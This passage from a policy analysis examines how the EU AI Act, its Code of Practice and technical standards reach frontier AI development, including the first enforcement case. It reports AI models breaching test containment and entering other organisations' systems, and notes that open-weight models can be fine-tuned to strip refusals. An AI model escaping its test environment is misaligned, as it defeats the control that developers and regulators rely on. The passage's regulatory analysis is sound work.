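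Open-weight models seem at first to be the best case for the second premise. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot turn features on or off by location, and it cannot rely on a filter, because anyone who runs a copy can leave the filter out. To meet a European duty to make the model safer, it has to change the weights or the training data, and everyone who downloads the model gets the change. Publishing an unaltered version for other countries would defeat the purpose, since Europeans could download that one too.

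A developer can also use a licence to withhold a model from one market, as Meta did with Llama 3.2 and Llama 4. Its licences barred individuals living in the EU, and companies with their main place of business there, from using the models that process images. The restriction did not apply to end users of products containing these models. A European start-up could not lawfully build on Llama 4, but its customers could use an American competitor's product that did. Such a licence deters a bank with a legal department more than it deters an anonymous programmer, who can find a copy on another website.

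Regulators have the opposite difficulty, because most of their sanctions assume that the developer still controls the product. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, from August 2026 the Commission's powers over models include recall. A recall of published weights could only remove the file from the developer's page and from European websites that host it, because nobody can call back downloaded copies.

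A fine or the loss of the European market is also less of a threat to a developer that gives its weights away. A Chinese developer that does this and has few paying customers in Europe would lose little by ignoring the rule. One that also sells access to its model there, or hopes to, has more reason to comply.

Authorities can turn instead to the European companies that modify or use the model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the Act's duties among the original developer, those who fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose), those who build it into products and those who deploy the products. According to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, when the EU published the Code in 2025, the AI Office was still planning guidance on how far the rules apply to anyone who modifies a model, and on the exemption for models under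 free and open-source licences.

Safeguards added by whoever runs a model address only some risks. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can add a filter, keep records and check the model's answers before staff rely on them. But it cannot redo the original training, and its precautions do nothing about a criminal who runs the same weights at home.

The criminal can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. Knowledge that the developer left out of the training data is harder to restore, because the criminal has to find the missing material and train the model on it. The most durable safeguards for an open-weight model are therefore those the developer builds in before publication, while the model is still outside the European market.

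## The EU AI Act: what it reaches and how it has been enforced

A developer that leaves dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data does so before offering the model in Europe, so the EU can require this safeguard only if its law applies before then. The third premise of the argument that production need not be controlled is that the duty must cover development as well as sale. The AI Act is the best available test of this premise because hardly any other state without a frontier developer has rules that apply to a model before its release.

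### How the duty attaches

The Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, even if they built them elsewhere. Article 2, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers in other countries. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can do this through a download, a cloud service, an app or an API. The Act therefore covers OpenAI when it offers a model to customers in Madrid, even if it trained the model in Texas.

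Training compute largely determines which duties apply. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* notes that the higher threshold is under review. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 in about 29 days, and 100 chips would reach 10^23 in the same time.

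The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the duties that apply to all general-purpose models. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the duties to document the model and to inform companies that build on it, unless the model carries systemic risk.

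A developer can meet nearly all of Article 53 without changing the model's weights. The exception is the copyright policy, which may affect what training data the developer collects.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* also lists duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The duty to mitigate is the most likely to change a model. It covers risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model, so its wording includes risks that arise before the model is sold. But a developer can respond to a risk by filtering requests in Europe alone instead of retraining the model.

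These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, the European Commission gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission enforces these duties itself, through the AI Office. By contrast, 27 national authorities share enforcement of the GDPR, and some of them have been slow. For the first year, the Commission could only ask model developers to cooperate. It gained the powers in the table on 2 August 2026, a date that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as steps of rising severity.

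| Power | When the Commission can use it | What the company faces |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | To assess whether the company complies | It must hand over its documentation and any other information needed |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or the Scientific Panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk | It must give access to the model, which can include source code |
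| Request measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate | It may have to comply with a duty, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | When the company breaches its duties or obstructs the Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of €500 million is €15 million. For Alphabet, Christoph puts the maximum at over €9 billion. The Act combines a fine with the loss of the market, the two penalties in the earlier invented example. Together they deter a company at a much lower probability of punishment than a fine alone.

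The Commission can order a company to supply a missing document more easily than it can order it to make a model safer. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* reproduces the Act's original wording, which lets the Commission tell a company to comply with Articles 53 and 54. (Article 54 requires companies outside the EU to appoint a representative there.) The clause doesn't mention Article 55. The Commission can order a company to mitigate a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model has no such condition, though a company would surely challenge a recall based on weak evidence.

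A case can also end by agreement. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct.

The European Commission says on its AI Act Service Desk that "technical compliance dialogues" are its first tool of choice and that it keeps its formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. In July 2026, an official also promised a "constructive dialogue" with developers in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

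### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks but gives no procedure. The Code of Practice provides one in its safety and security chapter. Pistillo (2025) shows in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that this chapter covers more of the development process than the Act's text does. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

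Companies that sign this chapter commit to assessing and mitigating systemic risks along "the entire model lifecycle", including before the model reaches the market. They also commit to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. A signatory that took this literally would stop a training run when a test gave a bad enough result. That would change how models are developed, which is the third of the four levels of effect. However, each developer decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, so a lenient company can make the same commitment as a strict one and still continue after a bad result.

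Signatories also send the AI Office a Model Report, which describes how the company has used the model, including any use in developing or overseeing other models, and outlines the techniques it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. If the reports are accurate, they can give regulators in Brussels some information about work inside Californian laboratories.

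The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets specific deadlines for its signatories. For example, they must file a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

Most of the companies concerned have signed the code of practice, according to the Commission's Service Desk. Christoph names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter in 2025, after objecting to the copyright rules, and Meta signed nothing. Both companies must still comply with the Act. Article 53 requires a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories and that other companies should expect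 more requests for information. Signing therefore makes compliance easier to demonstrate but does not change a company's legal duties.

xAI accepted the safety chapter, which covers development the most, but refused the rest, including the copyright chapter. The safety chapter may have been easier to accept because it requires little that a frontier developer would not do anyway.

### Changes in practice and their causes

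There is good evidence for that explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a safety policy in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act. Such a policy lists levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards the company promises once a model reaches them. Pistillo cites 2025 versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of which include a threshold for automating AI research. The companies also published test results for this ability when they released new models. If one of them tests a model for it today, the reason may be the Code, the company's own policy, or both.

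California's Senate Bill 53 also makes the EU AI Act's effect harder to judge, because it requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. A company that writes a fuller risk assessment in 2026 may be doing so mainly for California and only secondarily for the AI Office.

The law's influence is easier to see in practices that had little reason to exist without it.

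| Practice | Before the EU duty | Since the duty began | Likely role of the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Leading developers already ran them | Developers discuss them with the AI Office | Makes it harder to stop testing, with little sign that the tests themselves changed |
| Published summary of training content | Voluntary | Required, but about 20 companies had apparently not complied by late August 2026 | Strong for companies that used the EU's template |
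| Notice to the Commission of a systemic-risk model in development | None | Required | The main reason the notice exists |
| Reports of serious incidents to the Commission | None | OpenAI and Anthropic reported theirs before the public knew | Probably strong |

The best evidence of the law's influence on the incident reports is their timing. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. The Act required companies to report serious incidents, and on 2 August the Commission would gain the power to impose fines. The companies might have briefed such an important regulator anyway, but the Act gave them a specific office to inform and a reason to do so promptly.

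The missing training summaries suggest that companies may not comply with duties without penalties. Publishing a summary is among the easiest of the Act's requirements to meet and doesn't affect the model, yet about 20 companies had apparently not done it a year after the duty began.

All these changes concern what the Commission or the public can learn. The Commission also claims to have affected what developers do, saying it held the dialogues with providers "to improve their practices to assess and mitigate systemic risks". It names no company or changed practice. The claim may well be true, since engineers often revise a test plan after informed questions, and confidentiality rules would keep such a revision out of public view. But outsiders can't tell whether providers have improved their practices or only written better reports.

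### Research, testing and use inside the company

The Act's wording is partly inconsistent on whether it covers model development. Article 2(8), in the copy held by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, excludes any "research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose model, as SpringLex reproduces it, also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet Article 55 covers risks that stem from development, and the Commission expects developers to notify it as soon as they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

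The provisions fit together best if offering a model in the EU brings the earlier work on it under the Act. While a company is training a model, the AI Office can do little beyond receiving the notice and asking questions. Once the company offers the model in the EU, the office can ask how the company assessed its risks during training and treat a poor answer as a breach. Recital 25 of the Act, which explains the exclusion, supports this reading. The exclusion's stated aim, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is to protect innovation and the freedom of science, but the recital preserves the duty to comply once the research results in a product on the EU market.

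On this reading, the third premise holds for models that a developer intends to sell in Europe, because a company that expects questions later has a reason to test properly from the start. But the AI Office gains its firmest powers only when the model goes on sale. If a dangerous test harms someone in March and the model goes on sale in September, the Office gains those powers six months after the harm.

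The research exemption has limits. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company can't offer an unfinished product to the public and call it research. Article 2(6) requires scientific research to be the model's "sole purpose", which rules out a model that helps scientists but also writes the company's billing software. Since Article 2(8) covers only work done before release, a company would struggle to use it for testing a model it already sells in Europe.

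Internal use is the hardest case, because the model may never reach the market. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A company could keep a stronger model to itself indefinitely and use it to write code or build the next model. Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use, but concludes that it arguably does, unless the company developed and uses the model solely for scientific research. In his view, the Act does not cover work done before the company starts using the model internally.

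Part of his argument relies on the phrase "putting into service", which the Act defines as supplying an AI system for first use, including for the provider's "own use in the Union". A developer that gives its staff in Paris an assistant built on an unreleased model has arguably put that assistant into service.

A related argument starts from the Act's Recital 97, which the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) summarises. A model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt if they are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights, but this exemption excludes systemic-risk models, which include nearly every model a frontier developer would use for its own research.

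Both arguments are weaker if only engineers in San Francisco use the model, because their employer is then not using it "in the Union", and losing an exception does not by itself create a link to the EU. The Commission's FAQ provides a possible link because it counts internal processes that are essential for providing a product to others. A model that screens European customers' requests for abuse would probably qualify. The Commission could try the same argument for a model that helps to design the next product, but the company would reply that its European customers never depended on that model.

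California's law expressly covers internal use, so applying it to the state's developers doesn't require a legal argument about where their engineers work. The EU needs such an argument to reach a similar result.

### The first enforcement case

A dispute over testing arose within days of the Commission gaining its new powers. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three other organisations during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials told reporters that they were in contact with both companies and might follow up more formally. Tech Policy Press reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, criticised Europe's response as "silence".

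In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm acts as the EU representative of model developers and saw the process from their side, describes supervision until then as "very cooperative". He thinks the requests showed that the AI Office now expected companies to have their documents ready and either to have signed the Code or to comply in another way.

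One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks. These companies were asked for the missing summaries and an explanation of how they comply with copyright law.

Reports differ on the number of companies involved. Mondaq gives more than 30 for the copyright set alone. The Polish news report *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, from TVN24, says Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, spoke of about ten companies for safety and about 20 for copyright. The Swiss news report *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, from cash.ch, gives more than 30 for both sets together. Virkkunen's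 figures fit that total, so Mondaq probably reported the total as the copyright figure.

Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. She added that the AI Office had sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work. This guidance may matter more than the questions, because a company that asks an outside evaluator to follow it will probably use the results in every market.

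The July incidents became a separate case in October. On 9 October Virkkunen convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office. She spoke there of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Five days later, in Dublin, she said that the AI Office had begun to enforce the rules. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the investigation the same day. According to the summary of that report in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient.

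The European Commission later outlined the AI Office's questions to both companies in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, including any that had not become public, and whether the EU was affected. It also asked what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. These questions concern work inside the laboratory, whereas the worry behind the third premise was that regulation would reach only labels and manuals.

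Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, citing people familiar with the matter. The decision could come that month or slip to January. Bloomberg added that the probes could increase tension with the United States. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. At that point the Commission had not publicly found a breach, ordered a measure or imposed a fine.

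Four months from new powers to planned proceedings is quick for a regulator. Christoph says the nearest comparison is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. None of the early cases under that law led to a fine in the first year.

### Whether a failed test falls under the Act

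Some lawyers object that the Commission has no case because the Act covers models on the market, not testing. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico replied that the Commission will not apply the rules to the testing phase as such, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

The official's reply makes practical sense. The exemption exists so that researchers can work without asking permission, and breaking into someone else's computers is no longer research in the ordinary sense. The reply has a weaker basis in the Act's text. The Act applies when a model is placed on the market or put into service, and a model's escape from a test is neither. The definition of systemic risk does mention a significant impact on the EU market, but it describes a kind of risk and doesn't extend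 the Act to new companies or models. The rule on real-world testing also gives the reply limited support, because the developers had meant to keep these tests isolated.

Bloomberg's sources suggest a different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The legal breach would then be the developer's earlier failure to foresee the breakout, with the breakout as evidence. This fits Article 55, which covers risks that stem from development. The argument is strongest for a model that was already on sale in the EU when the company tested it. If no European customer had used the model, the Commission would have to show that a company's duties for its released models extend to its next model.

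The Code may help here because both companies signed it, as Punto Informatico points out, and its safety chapter covers the period before release. But the Code is a way to show compliance, and the Act remains the law. A company could argue that a promise in the Code can't extend the Commission's powers to activities the Act doesn't cover. If that argument succeeded, the Code's promises about development would depend largely on the companies' good will.

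Timing is also a problem, because both companies disclosed their incidents in July, before the Commission could fine a model developer. Their duties already applied, so the Commission can argue that any failure to meet them in July was a breach. The companies can answer that a fine for it would be retroactive. A fine for their current practice would not raise this problem, which may be one reason the AI Office asked what they have changed.

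Similar doubts affect the duty to report incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident and notes that OpenAI did inform the AI Office, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable. The duty falls on providers of systemic-risk models, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models that have not reached the market. If an unreleased model broke into a computer in Ohio, its developer could argue that it had no duty to report it, and the AI Office would then learn least about the newest models.

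The case could also end without an answer to any of these questions. OpenAI and Anthropic might offer to change how they isolate their tests, and the Commission could make the offer binding and close the matter without a court ruling on whether Article 2(8) covers what happened in July. A stricter test environment in California would protect people well beyond Europe.

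## Technical standards as a route of influence

If OpenAI and Anthropic promise to isolate their tests better, someone will have to define good isolation. Laws rarely go into that much detail, but technical standards often do. A technical standard is a document that specifies what a product or process should be like or how to test it, and companies are normally free to ignore it. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) describes a great fire in Baltimore that drew crews from as far away as New York. Most of them could only watch because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants.

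A voluntary standard can become hard to avoid. A law can require it or reward companies that follow it. A government department or a large company can refuse to buy anything that doesn't meet it, and an insurer could make it a condition of cover. A World Trade Organization agreement also obliges members to base their product rules on international standards whenever possible, partly to stop countries from using standards to keep out imports. In 1986, for example, a Japanese safety association adopted a standard that no foreign ski met, supposedly because Japanese snow was different. Japan's young ski industry had asked for the standard.

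Regulations and codes of practice can cover the same subjects, but they differ in who writes them and in their legal force.

| Document | Who writes it | Must a company follow it? | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | A legislature or public authority | Yes | It avoids penalties |
| Technical standard | Experts in a standards body, often from companies | Only if a law or contract says so | Compatible products and buyers who ask for the standard |
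| Harmonised standard | A European standards body, at the Commission's request | No | Authorities presume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers |
| The AI Act's Code of Practice | Independent experts working with the AI Office | Only if it signs | A recognised way to show compliance |

### Who shapes the text

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) produced about 80% of international product standards when Büthe and Mattli wrote. Each country has one vote on the final draft, but the experts in a working group make most of the decisions long before that vote. They settle the scope first and the details later, and they cannot reopen a settled stage unless the members reject the draft outright. Objections also need a technical reason. A country that first reads the text shortly before the vote can therefore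 change little.

Büthe and Mattli therefore expect countries to do best when they get involved early and present a common position. Most European countries have a single national standards body, which tells firms about new proposals and forms that position. The United States has several hundred competing bodies, which share news from ISO only with their own members. Büthe and Mattli tested this theory in a 2001–02 survey that drew 1,385 responses from American and European manufacturers. American firms found more often than European firms that the first draft of an international standard differed from their existing practice. Both groups rated early involvement as the main reason for success.

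The survey shows that well-organised producers do better than badly organised ones, but it doesn't show that a well-organised country can succeed without any producers. The surveyed firms made chemicals, steel, medical devices and similar goods, and the successful Europeans were producers themselves. The finding is therefore less encouraging than it seems for a state without a frontier developer, even though good organisation costs less than a training run.

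The opposing view is that the companies with the technical knowledge write the standards. Büthe and Mattli's own account partly supports this, since most participants come from industry and their employers pay for their time and travel. A delegate who has never worked on a frontier model will also struggle to challenge a developer's claim that a proposed test is unworkable, especially since objections need technical reasons.

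A non-producing state can still bring to standards committees its vote, evidence of harm from its own hospitals and courts, and experts from public testing institutes. It can also write the finished standard into its law. Büthe and Mattli note that India, Brazil and other developing countries increasingly wrote international standards into law, which effectively forced American firms to follow them or lose fast-growing markets. Civil society groups can contribute too. *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026) describes how the human rights group WITNESS joined European and international AI committees through Britain's national standards body and proposed ways to evaluate watermarks. WITNESS also found that the participants were overwhelmingly company representatives.

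### China's wireless standard

A state with a large market can try to bypass standards committees and make its own standard compulsory. In 2003 China decided to require wireless network equipment sold there to use a Chinese security standard called WAPI, rather than one from the IEEE, an engineers' association based in the United States. Eastwood, introducing a panel at an American standards conference in 2004, said that China had disclosed the required encryption method only to selected domestic manufacturers, including Huawei and ZTE, so foreign companies would have to work with these competitors to sell in China.

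China first set a WAPI deadline of 1 December 2003, then moved it to 1 June 2004 under American pressure (The Register, 2004). The US secretaries of state and commerce and the trade representative signed a joint letter about WAPI. Intel, Texas Instruments and Broadcom each said they would not sell the affected products in China after 31 May (Consortium Standards Bulletin, 2019). Vice President Dick Cheney raised the matter with Chinese officials in April. On 21 April 2004, Vice Premier Wu Yi announced that China would delay the requirement indefinitely (Rollins, 2004). Network Computing's *China Backs Off WAPI Proposal* adds that foreign companies would no longer have to work with Chinese ones, and that China would take WAPI to international standards bodies.

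China's WAPI standard also failed at ISO. Government Technology reports that the Chinese delegation walked out of a meeting in Frankfurt in February 2005 and that ISO's members rejected WAPI on 7 March 2006. They approved the IEEE's standard, 802.11i, instead. According to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*, the Chinese group behind WAPI accused the IEEE of misleading ISO and claimed to have 49 pieces of evidence.

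China had a large market and could exclude products from it, but it depended on foreign companies for the chips. If those companies had carried out their threat to leave, they would have lost sales, and Chinese computer makers and their customers would have lost their supply. Frontier AI is similar in that a few developers supply models that many businesses in other countries rely on.

The comparison is imperfect because WAPI's secret encryption method and forced partnerships gave foreign companies reasons to refuse besides the cost of a new chip. An open standard might have met less resistance. WAPI also required equipment that differed from what the rest of the world used, whereas a standard for testing AI models would not require a different product.

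The ISO vote fits Büthe and Mattli's theory only in part. As the theory would predict, China was hurt by coming to ISO late, after trying to impose its standard at home. But the fragmented American system, which the theory treats as a handicap, did not prevent a clear American win in a field where American companies had the chips and the expertise. Büthe and Mattli also concluded, in a summary for The Regulatory Review, that states play little role in international standard-setting. States played a larger role in the WAPI case, at least before it reached the committee.

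*Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* finds that China has since dramatically increased its participation and leadership in ISO and IEC.

### The European committee for AI standards

Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write most of the technical detail behind EU product law. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission asked for standards in 2023 and amended its request in 2025 to match the final AI Act. According to the Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the request covers high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or law enforcement, and leaves out the duties for general-purpose models. JTC 21's work therefore concerns products that companies may build on a frontier model, rather than the model itself.

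CEN and CENELEC missed an autumn 2025 deadline for the standards and then aimed for the end of 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. Adam Leon Smith's newsletter attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, the need for agreement within an unusually large committee, and legal requirements that existing international work did not cover. In October 2025 the two organisations allowed that committee, JTC 21, to skip the final formal vote on a draft if the preceding consultation was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee would then deal with any comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members thought the measures could undermine consensus.

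The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. WITNESS expected the other standards by early 2027.

EN 18286 describes a quality management system, meaning the procedures and records by which a company controls its own work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard covers governance, documentation and control over an AI system's whole life. A recruitment software vendor that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity with one article of the Act, on quality management. The vendor may well use the same procedures for its products everywhere, since running two management systems would be awkward. That could change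 the vendor's product worldwide, the second level of effect, without changing the frontier model inside it. At most, the vendor might ask the model's developer for better documentation.

Even this effect will take time, because the late standards delayed the law. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 to allow time for the standards to be finished. The Commission could have written "common specifications" instead, but in February 2026 it was not planning to. By relying on standards, the EU let the pace of a private committee affect when companies must comply.

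The Commission has limited influence over the text of the standards. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, without drafting or voting. The Commission can refuse to recognise a finished standard. In February 2025 it reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with how detailed the requirements were.

Accounts conflict over who writes the drafts. In a letter of January 2025, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that most participants came from industry. Euronews (2025) reported a campaign group's estimate that civil society made up only 9% of members. A year later, the Commission cited a committee questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The balance may have changed, but the last figure combines different groups, and a consultant who calls himself independent may have industry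 clients. Outsiders cannot settle the question because CEN and CENELEC do not publish the experts' affiliations. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### ISO/IEC 42001

The best-known international standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard that a joint committee of ISO and IEC published in 2023. It requires an organisation to have policies for AI, assign responsibility for them, assess risks and correct its mistakes. Both a frontier developer and a bank that only buys AI software can use it.

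An auditor who checks a developer against ISO/IEC 42001 examines the organisation and doesn't measure what its models can do. Suppose a developer has a written procedure for assessing the risk of cyberattacks, a manager in charge and records of every meeting. It could satisfy the auditor on these points even if its test missed the model's most dangerous ability. The certificate would also be weak evidence that the standard had changed the developer's practices, because a large developer may have had such procedures already. The standard can affect how a company organises development, which relates to the third level of effect, but it leaves the company largely free to decide which risks are acceptable.

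The Commission decided that companies could not use ISO/IEC 42001 to meet the AI Act's quality management duty. It found "foundational differences" in how the two texts understand risk and in the purpose of their management systems. A developer that follows the international standard therefore can't rely on it for the presumption of conformity that EN 18286 gives. Europe's need for a separate text weakens the case for standards as a route to one worldwide practice.

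### Shared methods for testing models

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works directly on how to test models. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* is the British government's announcement of the new name and role. Most members have no frontier developer, and China is not a member, although it has frontier developers.

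In July 2026 the Network published guidance for outside evaluators, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests that a computer can grade, often with the help of another model. Evaluators first define the ability they want to measure and check that the test measures it. They next decide how to ask the questions and score the answers, and then try to draw out the model's best performance, because a badly worded question can make a capable model look weak.

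A shared testing method matters because the same model can score differently under different methods. Suppose an institute in Tokyo asks a model 100 questions about finding software flaws, using the default settings, and it answers 20 correctly. An institute in London spends a week improving the instructions first and gets 45 correct answers from the same model. Unless both institutes record what they did, a regulator could mistake the difference in method for a difference between two versions of the model.

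The guidance applies to frontier models but excludes several kinds of test that matter most for them: attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves problems specific to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, to other documents. Those problems include how to keep the test environment isolated, and that isolation failed in July 2026. The Network may cover some of these subjects later.

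The United States, a producing state, also had a large part in writing the text. The guidance builds on a draft from NIST, the American standards agency. CAISI (2026), the NIST centre that represents the United States in the Network, said that the group's preliminary consensus reflected many of its own efforts and that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". This fits the view that technical knowledge determines who writes a standard. American influence need not make the guidance worse, and it may make American developers more willing to accept it. But other members will find it harder to add a test that those developers dislike.

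Developers do not have to follow the guidance, but it could still affect development, the third level, if the evaluators they hire adopt it or a regulator refers to it. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice already requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results hold outside the test. A signatory could use the Network's method to help meet these requirements.

### The missing standard for frontier models

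The AI Act lets developers use a harmonised standard to show that they meet their duties for general-purpose models, but the current request to JTC 21 does not cover one for these models. Such a standard could specify how to isolate a test, how long testers should try to draw out a dangerous ability and what result should stop a release. It would affect how models are developed more than any of the management standards do, but it would reduce the risk only if the tests found the dangerous abilities.

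The slow pace of standard-setting would be a problem. A European standard takes six years on average, and an October 2026 proposal from the European Commission would cut that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Several generations of frontier models could be released and replaced in either period. The proposal would also let companies use interim results to show compliance and allow other organisations to contribute when the need is urgent or highly specialised. Those organisations could include public testing institutes, which can revise a method faster than a committee of national delegations. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal.

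## Laws and norms that other states copy

An exported norm is a rule or expectation that starts in one state or group of states and then guides conduct elsewhere. A government that wants rules for frontier models can copy another country's law instead of waiting for a European standard. If enough governments copy the same law, a developer faces the same rule in most of its markets.

Norms can spread between states in at least three ways. A legislature can copy a foreign law, as many did with the GDPR. States can sign a common text and carry it out at home. A norm can also bind states in practice even if they never accepted it, because their allies and customers treat a breach as disgraceful. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* counts copied laws and international agreements among four things that people call the Brussels Effect. His list doesn't include pressure on a state that refuses to sign. For frontier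 AI, that pressure could matter most, since either producing state may reject a text that others wrote.

### The landmine treaty

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty outlaws the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Campaign groups and a coalition of mostly small and medium-sized states pushed it through outside the usual disarmament talks, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa that December. The United States, Russia and China, all major producers, did not join.

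Practice changed anyway, even in some countries that had not signed the treaty. Open international trade in the mines almost stopped. The United States has hardly used them since the 1991 Gulf War and stopped making them in 1997. It had banned exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, which therefore cannot have caused that decision but may have made it harder to reverse. American policy still changed with the president. Barack Obama limited the use of mines to the Korean Peninsula in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but approved sending mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine since 2022.

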